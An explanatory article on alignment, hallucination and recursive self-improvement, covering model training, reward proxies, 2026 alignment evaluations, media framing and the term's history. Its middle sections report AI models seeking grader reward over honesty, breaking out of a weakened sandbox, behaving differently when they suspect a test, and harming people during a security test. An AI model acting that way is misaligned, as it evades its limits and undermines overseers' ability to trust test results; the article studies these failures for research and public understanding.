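# Alignment, hallucination and runaway intelligence: what the terms mean and how they became public fears

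## The background: how AI models are made and where the three terms apply

Alignment, hallucination and runaway intelligence are terms from artificial intelligence (AI) research that have entered public debate. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want, and also the research field that works on this. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a system presents as true. Runaway intelligence is a popular name for what might follow if AI systems repeatedly built better AI systems, faster than people could keep up. Researchers call that process recursive self-improvement (RSI).

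By autumn 2026 news outlets were explaining RSI to general readers. The Associated Press did so in September, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* A few weeks later the Harvard Gazette, in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), asked the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain for a layperson's definition. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The wording of such questions matters. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October poll in which only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction.

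### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems behind these stories are language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model simply as a machine that predicts the next token, which is roughly a word. Some words are split into several tokens, so "unbelievable" may become "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of tokens before training starts, and it typically has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

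Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. After Barolo's example phrase, "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the remaining 78% over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. A one-page answer takes several hundred draws.

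A setting called temperature adjusts the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and "participants" leads "students" by 8 to 3. At τ = 0.5 the lead grows to 64 to 9, or about seven to one, while at τ = 2 it shrinks to about 1.6 to one. Higher temperatures make the text more varied but less predictable and coherent. Because the software draws words at random, the same question can produce different answers, and one may be right and another wrong.

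The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model through an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Dolma, a collection published in full, holds three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from a web archive. At each position, the training program hides what follows, takes the model's probabilities for the next token and compares them with the token the writer used. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. In Barolo's example, the penalty would be −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if the text continued with "participants", and about 3.5 if it continued with "students". The program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands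 of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

No person has to label anything, because the right answer is the next word in the document, whether or not the document is accurate. Text is full of facts, so a model learns many of them this way, but it also learns the form of factual statements. For example, "The study found that participants" is a good continuation even when there is no study.

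Pretraining produces a base model, which completes text but does not reliably follow instructions. A user who types in a question may get more questions back, as if the model were continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) calls "the thing that actually talks to you".

Post-training usually begins with more next-token prediction, this time on example conversations in which an assistant answers well. OpenAI's early InstructGPT model used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations from human writers; developers now often use millions, many of them machine-written. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank several answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a separate program, the reward model, which scores any answer by how much people would probably like it. They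 then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also limit how far the model can drift from its earlier state, so that it doesn't lose its general language ability. For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the human rankings with an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The answers raters approve of are usually helpful and accurate, but raters also like agreement. Barolo notes that this training encourages sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's premises even when doing so makes the answer less accurate.

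The public uses a larger system built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. In a chatbot, the model's output is text for a person to read. In an agent, the output can also be an instruction to other software. If a user requests today's weather in Vienna, a model on its own can only decline or make something up, because its training text ended months earlier. A model with tools can write a request in a fixed format that names a weather service and a city. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Agents repeat this loop over many steps, running programs, searching databases or using websites, and adjust their next steps based on the results. The report raises the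 concern that agents leave people less opportunity to step in before a mistake does harm.

### Where the three terms apply

Hallucination concerns whether a model's output matches the facts. To find one, a person has to check a statement against the facts, but doesn't need to know how the model works inside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information under "reliability challenges", along with flawed code and misleading advice, and treats loss of control under a separate heading.

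Alignment concerns what training has led a system to pursue. Barolo and many engineers also use the word for post-training itself, which can mislead, because a model may still pursue something its developers did not intend after post-training. A system can have either truthfulness or alignment without the other. An agent could describe each of its steps accurately while working towards something its user never asked for. A model that does its best to help can still be wrong about recent events. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, but its training text stopped in September 2024.

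Runaway self-improvement concerns who develops AI models. People at AI companies have done all the work described above, from collecting text to designing the reward, but agents are now taking over parts of it. Zittrain compares the idea to listing one's ancestors by asking for one's parents, then their parents, and so on, except that the line runs forwards, with each AI making a better successor. Companies disagree about how much of this has to happen before it counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", while others, according to the Los Angeles Times, count any AI contribution to improving models. On the looser definition, it began years ago, when programmers first used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. On Anthropic's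 definition, it had not happened by September 2026, when the company said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision.

The three terms also name different kinds of thing. Hallucination is an error that users can observe. Alignment is an unsolved research problem with observed failures, such as sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to find loopholes in their evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. Both behaviours make it harder to predict from a test what a model will do afterwards, though neither proves that the model has a settled aim of its own. Runaway self-improvement is a forecast with partial supporting evidence. AI does a growing share of AI research, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, argued in the Los Angeles Times that this research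 speeds up as AI takes on more of it, because AI works much faster than people. The share of work that AI does today does not show whether the gains would keep compounding. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science, for *Could AI ever build itself?*, that a self-improvement loop would also need better hardware and exhaustive real-world testing, which a model cannot supply by rewriting its own training.

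One of these problems can shrink while another grows, which makes progress hard to judge if "AI safety" is treated as a single quantity. According to the press release for the safety report, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, hallucinations had become less common, but some models could now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

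Public debate often merges the three terms. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* opens with the familiar complaints that AI hallucinates, forgets context and cannot plan, then presents self-improvement as a challenge to all of them. But a model that improves itself does not necessarily become more truthful. In *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?* (2026), the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that a review of 1,250 papers found self-improvement only in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. The reviewers warned that in other areas, a model that grades its own work may reinforce its confident mistakes.

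Alignment and self-improvement are more closely linked, so merging them has some justification. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems fully build their successors, how people secure, monitor and shape them matters much more. Any flaw in the goals of one generation could pass to the next, with fewer people able to notice it. OpenAI has said that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and also that an automated researcher could work on alignment. So a person who fears runaway AI usually also assumes that alignment will remain unsolved when AI systems can fully build their successors, but the fear does not depend on a similar assumption about hallucination.

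### Agenda-setting and framing

News coverage partly shapes how readers connect these terms, and communication researchers distinguish two ways it might affect people. One is agenda-setting, in which coverage influences which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, none of them firmly committed to a candidate, to name the key issues, and measured how much prominence the newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts serving the town gave to each. The correlation between the voters' emphasis and the media's was 0.967. McCombs and Shaw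 pointed out that this did not prove an effect, because they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group and had not followed what any one person read and then believed.

Framing affects how people understand an issue once they are thinking about it. The standard definition, from *Framing* (Entman, 1993), is that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more salient, to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Entman's example is US foreign news during the cold war, which identified civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

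Entman also retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With that wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22% chose it.

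News stories seldom offer such a clean comparison, because stories with different frames usually contain different facts too. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, complain that many studies confuse differences in framing with differences in facts, and so count almost any persuasion as framing. De Vreese and Lecheler acknowledge in *Framing Theory* that there is no single agreed definition; they describe a frame as a central organising idea that suggests what a controversy is about. Some researchers treat framing as a "second level" of agenda-setting, which Weaver (2007) explains is concerned with the attributes of an issue instead of the issue itself. Scheufele and Tewksbury disagree, arguing that agenda-setting works through memory, since people give weight to what comes easily to mind, whereas a frame connects one idea with another. A story might suggest,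 for instance, that a tax should be judged by its effect on unemployment. Framing does not imply an intention to deceive, since journalists have to simplify complicated subjects to fit the space they have.

Coverage of self-improving AI in autumn 2026 shows how the two differ. A month of prominent stories about RSI could lead more people to name it as an important issue, whatever the stories said. How they understood the issue would depend more on how the stories framed it. The Los Angeles Times story treats RSI largely as a question of control. It describes companies handing research over to machines, which Aguirre calls perhaps the worst idea in human history, and discusses a slowdown as the remedy. The Live Science article begins with the rising cost of building advanced models and examines whether self-improvement is a workable way to reduce it.

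Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence the audience, because people bring their own beliefs to what they read. An analysis of AI news can therefore show which frames readers were given, but not how they interpreted them, which requires evidence about the readers themselves.

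## What alignment means technically

Because developers cannot write "be helpful and honest" directly into a model's weights, they choose a score that a program can calculate for each output, and training adjusts the weights to raise it. This score is a proxy that can differ from what people want, and the trained system can come to pursue something different from either. "Pursue" here means that the system keeps bringing about the same result when its circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like a desire.

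### Bad proxies and wrongly learned goals

The difference between a goal and its proxy troubled people long before AI. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that drills its pupils for one exam can raise their scores without teaching them much more of the subject.

Suppose an answer's score is its real quality plus an error, such as how persuasive it sounds, and that the two are independent and have the same distribution. An answer that scores 4 points above average will be, on average, 2 points better and 2 points more persuasive. Choosing answers by score still yields better answers, but the score overstates the improvement, by 2 points here and by 5 points for an answer that scores 10 above average. The overstatement grows if persuasiveness is easier to increase than quality, because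 training increases whatever raises the score most easily.

Test results are proxies too. If a model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, the result is no longer evidence that the model has the skill being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automatic monitor to look for this cheating and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. A configuration error made one cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model tried to reach the system that ran the test, but did no damage.

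A system can also learn the wrong goal even when every score it receives is correct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so both behaviours earned the same reward. When the researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it. Similarly, a program for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image, which helped in training because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

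If developers have chosen a bad proxy (reward misspecification), they need a better way of scoring the system. If the system has learned a different goal even though the scoring was sound (goal misgeneralisation), they need more varied training situations, such as levels with the coin in the middle. An investigator can usually tell which has happened by checking whether the developers would still stand by the training scores.

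### Training on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds its proxy out of people's choices. In the simplest version, the model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these pairs and train the reward model on them. Its training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

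Here r(chosen) is the reward model's score for the answer that the rater picked, r(rejected) is its score for the other answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number z into a probability. It gives 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows. So σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) is the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice, and the loss is the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula includes the rater's choice but no measure of whether either answer is true.

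Developers then freeze the reward model and adjust the language model to maximise a second quantity:

average r(answer) − β × D(new ‖ original)

The average covers many requests and the language model's answers to them. "New" is the model in training, and "original" is a frozen copy from before this stage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Each possible answer to a request has one probability under the new model and another under the original. For that request, D is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, weighted by how often the new model gives each answer. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The developers choose β (beta), a positive number. The larger it is, the more training favors staying close to the original over gaining reward.

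For a single request, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This makes high-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely, and a smaller β makes the shift larger.

Suppose a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the model can give only two answers. "It opened in 1930" is confident and wrong, while "I believe it was 1932, but I'm not certain" is hedged and right. The original model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The raters have no time to look up the date, and 70 out of 100 prefer the confident answer.

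The reward model's average loss is lowest when the probability it assigns matches the raters' choices, that is, when σ(gap) = 0.7. The gap is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points in favour of the wrong answer. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. The odds rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 1.36, so the model now gives the wrong answer 58% of the time. The figure would be 37% with β at 1 and 88% with β at 0.25.

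The divergence penalty stops the rise at 58%. Suppose the right answer scores 0 and the wrong one scores 0.85. The unchanged model gets an average reward of 0.17 and no penalty. A model that always gave the wrong answer would get a reward of 0.85, but a penalty of about 0.80 would cancel almost all of it. At 58%, the reward is 0.49 and the penalty is 0.17, which gives the highest possible total, 0.32.

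This training has made the model more likely to sound assured without teaching it any history, and on this question the assured answer happened to contain the wrong date. A reward model that has seen many such pairs will probably score assured answers higher on other questions too, including those where the language model can only guess. Scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" also favor assured answers. If the raters had looked up the date and 90 out of 100 had picked the right answer, the same formulas with β at 0.5 would have cut the probability of the wrong answer from 20% to 0.3%.

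Even with better raters, a model could still learn the wrong goal. If every rater checked every fact, a model whose goal was to tell the truth and one whose goal was to get high ratings would give the same answers and earn the same scores. Their answers would differ only later, on questions nobody could check.

### Intent, values and assurance

Even a perfect training method would not settle what a system should be aligned with. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who works on existential risk from AI, distinguishes two meanings of "alignment". Intent alignment means the system tries to do what its user or developer intends. Value alignment means it acts in accordance with people's values, whether or not anyone has told it to. A translation app needs only intent alignment, since nobody expects it to solve a user's other problems. An agent that runs someone's affairs for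 months has to make choices its owner gave no instructions about. If its values differ slightly from the owner's, it may do things the owner dislikes, and the owner may be unable to regain control. How closely the values would have to match is an open question.

Alignment with a user's intent can conflict with alignment with human values. A model that helps a fraudster write convincing letters is aligned with its user's intent but with few people's values. A definition based on intent must also specify whose intent counts, because a user and a developer may want different things. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have set for it. This is close to intent alignment, but it includes the developer's or operator's limits.

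The essay treats assurance, or establishing whether alignment has succeeded, as a separate and perhaps harder problem. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than programming its goals line by line, so they have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. The essay criticises companies for calling a model aligned when they mean only that it seems so to their staff. A badly aligned model could pass every test its developers had thought of, and people could in principle lack good grounds to trust a model that was well aligned.

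Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of an attempt at assurance. It sets out numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. The report supports the last claim with four kinds of evidence: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, its examination of how it trained these models, and its direct tests of their alignment. Further claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage if a model turned out to be misaligned. The report also lists ways its argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company thinks.

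Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, so a system can be aligned and still fail to do what people want because it doesn't know how. A system can also have an ability and not use it. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's first model, could translate, but a user had to prompt it in the right way, for instance by typing a list of English fruits with their French names and leaving the last one blank. If asked directly, it might do something else, because it was only a base model. Post-training made its successors much more useful, partly by getting them to apply abilities they already had. One way to tell incapacity from misalignment is therefore to check whether the system shows the relevant knowledge or skill under other conditions.

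UK AISI applied a check of this kind after an incident in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, took harmful action against people unconnected to the test. The model might have thought these people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test and questioned the model about it. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently acted against them in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so simple ignorance does not explain its behaviour. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

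Alignment is a matter of degree. No language model has behaved as intended every time, so according to the essay, "How aligned is aligned enough?" is a more useful question than whether someone has "solved" alignment. The answer depends on what the system can do. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model to date and also the one that probably posed its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads climbers to more dangerous places. For example, a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks will misbehave about 10 times in 10,000 tasks. A successor that misbehaves a tenth as often but performs a million tasks will do so about 100 times, and it may have access to more important systems.

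### What researchers measured in 2026

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to distinguish models that do what their users or developers intend from models that do what they expect their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, to reward. The two kinds normally behave identically. The researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is a form of wrongly learned goal, in which the model comes to pursue the score itself or the judgement behind it.

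The difference shows only when the grader and the people want different things, so the researchers created disagreements artificially. They described fictional worlds, had a language model expand each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of the model under study on them. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of programming and users another. The other copy learned the reverse. The styles were deliberately trivial, for instance single or double quotation marks, so that neither was correct. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If R is the share of solutions that use a given style, the basic measure is

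R(if the grader wants it and users don't) − R(if users want it and the grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model agrees with the grader. For the programming styles, the researchers compared the logarithms of the odds rather than the shares, because a style that already appears in nearly every solution has little room to become more common.

The researchers made the preferences conflict because a simpler design had given misleading results. In a preliminary trial, they took a model that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents claiming that European Union law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that aimed to please its users could have adopted the grader's preferred style because it inferred that users liked it too. Making the users' and grader's preferences conflict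 rules out that explanation. The researchers tested the improved method on models that they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that did not include safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the checkpoints tended to side with the grader more as training went on. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little or not at all, so the checkpoints had not just become more responsive to everything in the documents.

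In another test, with higher stakes, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. After reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time, so it mostly followed the grader in both cases. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 78. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, which suggests that its honest behaviour depended on what it expected a grader to reward.

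In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. Together, the results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking. They don't measure how common it is in the products people use, because the o3 versions had no safety training and the tests covered mainly programming. The method is also imperfect, because some models identified a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose whatever they predicted the testers would prefer.

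Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, measured conduct directly. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by going outside the sandbox, so a model that respected its limits had to fail. The company counted how often each model used passwords or files from outside:

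| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800, too few to show a real difference. The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so the percentages do not measure how often the models would break out of their limits in ordinary work.

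The newer model may also have behaved better because it more often suspected a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model with stricter safeguards) voiced such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In UK AISI's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

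This weakens a test. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 of 100 runs, and misbehaves in one of those 96 and two of the other four. The tester records misbehaviour in 3% of runs, although the rate was 50% when the model did not suspect a test. A second model that misbehaved in three of the 96 runs and none of the four would produce the same 3%. Four runs without suspicion are too few to tell the two models apart, and those are the runs that most resemble real use.

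A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if a model did so, the 96% would be harmless. The company tried to measure whether such thoughts affected behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. On the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these figures leave out what matters most, which is how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour and in which direction.

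In a small experiment posted on LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added sentence told it that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and it compares the models on a single artificial task. Still, it shows that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour, and that the size of this effect can change from one version to the next.

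A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In UK AISI's July incident, the model acted harmfully while believing that its targets were simulated. In such cases, a test might make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment, because the model's reasons for thinking that nobody real was involved were so poor. A model that can convince itself that a real situation is a simulation could do the same outside a test.

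### Whether today's techniques will carry over

Researchers disagree about whether these methods will still work on systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The worked example above gives a reason for doubt. The raters rewarded a false date because they did not check it, although they could have. As systems take on work that their overseers cannot check, more ratings will depend on how correct an answer looks. The automatic checks that developers use for mathematics and programming are also proxies. Højmark and colleagues' study used an automatic grader, and the o3 versions still learned to follow it.

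Højmark and colleagues also doubt that more of the usual training would fix reward-seeking. Moving the coin corrects an agent that always runs to the right, because running right then loses it points. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward loses nothing in any training situation, however varied. If its developers penalise some bad behaviour, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. The researchers expect the problem to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning and as models become better at recognising their circumstances.

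*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* adds two reasons. A smarter system may be able to deceive its overseers by behaving well while they watch. Also, because companies plan to have AI build its own successors, a superintelligent system might work so differently from today's language models that it would need different techniques for both alignment and assurance.

The main reason to expect the techniques to carry over is experience. Developers train each new model in a similar way to the last, so a long run of models without severe hidden misalignment is some evidence that the next one will not have it either. Anthropic's risk report makes this argument. The sandbox results also show that a more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. Developers do not have to rely on alignment alone, since they can limit what a model has access to and have other AI systems monitor it. Greater capability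 may also make some tests easier. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to have a clearer internal picture of who the user, the developer and the grader are, which would let researchers alter a model's beliefs about each more precisely.

The argument from experience is reasonable for small steps but weak for large ones. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of its risk report. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2, although it acknowledged that the model's greater capabilities had weakened parts of the argument. The commentary *Fable and Mythos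 5.2* tentatively agrees with the rating but warns that a company that only asks what has changed since the last model may dismiss each small change and keep using an argument that no longer holds.

Using AI to monitor AI faces a similar difficulty. A monitoring model typically reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text where the agent plans them, so it depends on that text reflecting what the agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used UK AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make such monitoring possible. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

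## How alignment entered public debate

People discussed the problem before it was called alignment. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued in the journal *Science* against the assumption that a machine can only do what its makers have put into it. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

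Wiener warned about machines that act too fast for people to stop them in time and pursue goals that people have stated badly. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice the country to win on points if the rules of the games did not match what the country wanted. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

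### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

An early name for the problem was "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. In 2001 the institute defined Friendly AI as the study of how to get advanced systems to benefit people without harming them. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recounts that Yudkowsky proposed having such a system carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, as far as their wishes agreed. The name "Friendly AI" caused misunderstandings because it suggested that the whole task was to give a machine kind values, when MIRI also had in mind measures such as restricting what a system can do. By 2014, as the field grew, the institute wanted a more neutral word.

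In November 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, joined a discussion on the website Edge about "the myth of AI". In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that the main concern was that machines might become very good at making decisions to serve an objective that people had specified badly, not that they might become conscious or evil. He explained mathematically that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

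Suppose a system has £100 to divide between production and pollution control, and its objective counts only production. The best plan by that measure is to spend all £100 on production. The system can choose this plan without any hostility to clean air, because every pound spent on pollution control leaves one less for production. If people care about clean air, this is a bad plan, and a better optimiser will find it more reliably.

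Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem, and said that people would have to solve it even for relatively unintelligent machines that work among them. From the start, then, he used the term for household robots as well as for catastrophes. In 2015 he suggested that a robot could learn values by observation. By watching its owner make coffee, it would learn that coffee matters to the owner, without itself coming to want coffee.

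In December 2014, MIRI published a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It defined an "aligned" system as one that is more intelligent than people and reliably pursues goals that benefit them.

Accounts differ on who thought of the word "alignment". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Russell suggested it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it in public, and that both Russell and MIRI disliked the rival name "the control problem", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred. But someone who asked Russell at a public event reports that he said he did not name the problem. Bensinger based his fullest account partly on a conversation with Yudkowsky, and warned that a colleague, Nate Soares, remembered events somewhat differently.

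The dates don't establish whether Russell or MIRI used the term first. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Bibliographies date Russell's essay to 14 November, but this may be the date of the whole Edge discussion, and his contribution appeared later than most of the others. MIRI had earlier written of systems "reliably aligned with the intentions" of their programmers. The phrase "value alignment" goes back at least to a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which few researchers cited. The record supports the conclusion that Russell and MIRI brought the word into use within weeks of each other and were in contact at the time.

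Writers were slow to adopt the new name. A contributor to Edge's 2015 collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* still used another of Bostrom's terms, the "value loading problem". Russell later returned to the word "control", including in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

People who used the word also meant different things by it. Russell was concerned with the goals a machine has, while MIRI was concerned with outcomes and so could count a method of safely confining a dangerous system as alignment work. The researcher Paul Christiano had written about "AI control" until Bensinger suggested the new term. Christiano used it more narrowly, for getting a system to try to do what people want, and later called this "intent alignment". By his definition, making an AI better at politics so that it does not accidentally start a war is not alignment work, because the AI is already trying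 to do what people want and lacks only skill. MIRI's own usage had also shifted by July 2016, when its agenda used "aligned" as short for aligned with the interests of the operators, a smaller group than humanity.

"Alignment" became the usual name for the field after the researcher Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing such research, opened that July. OpenAI and DeepMind also used the term. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* presented the subject to general readers in October 2020.

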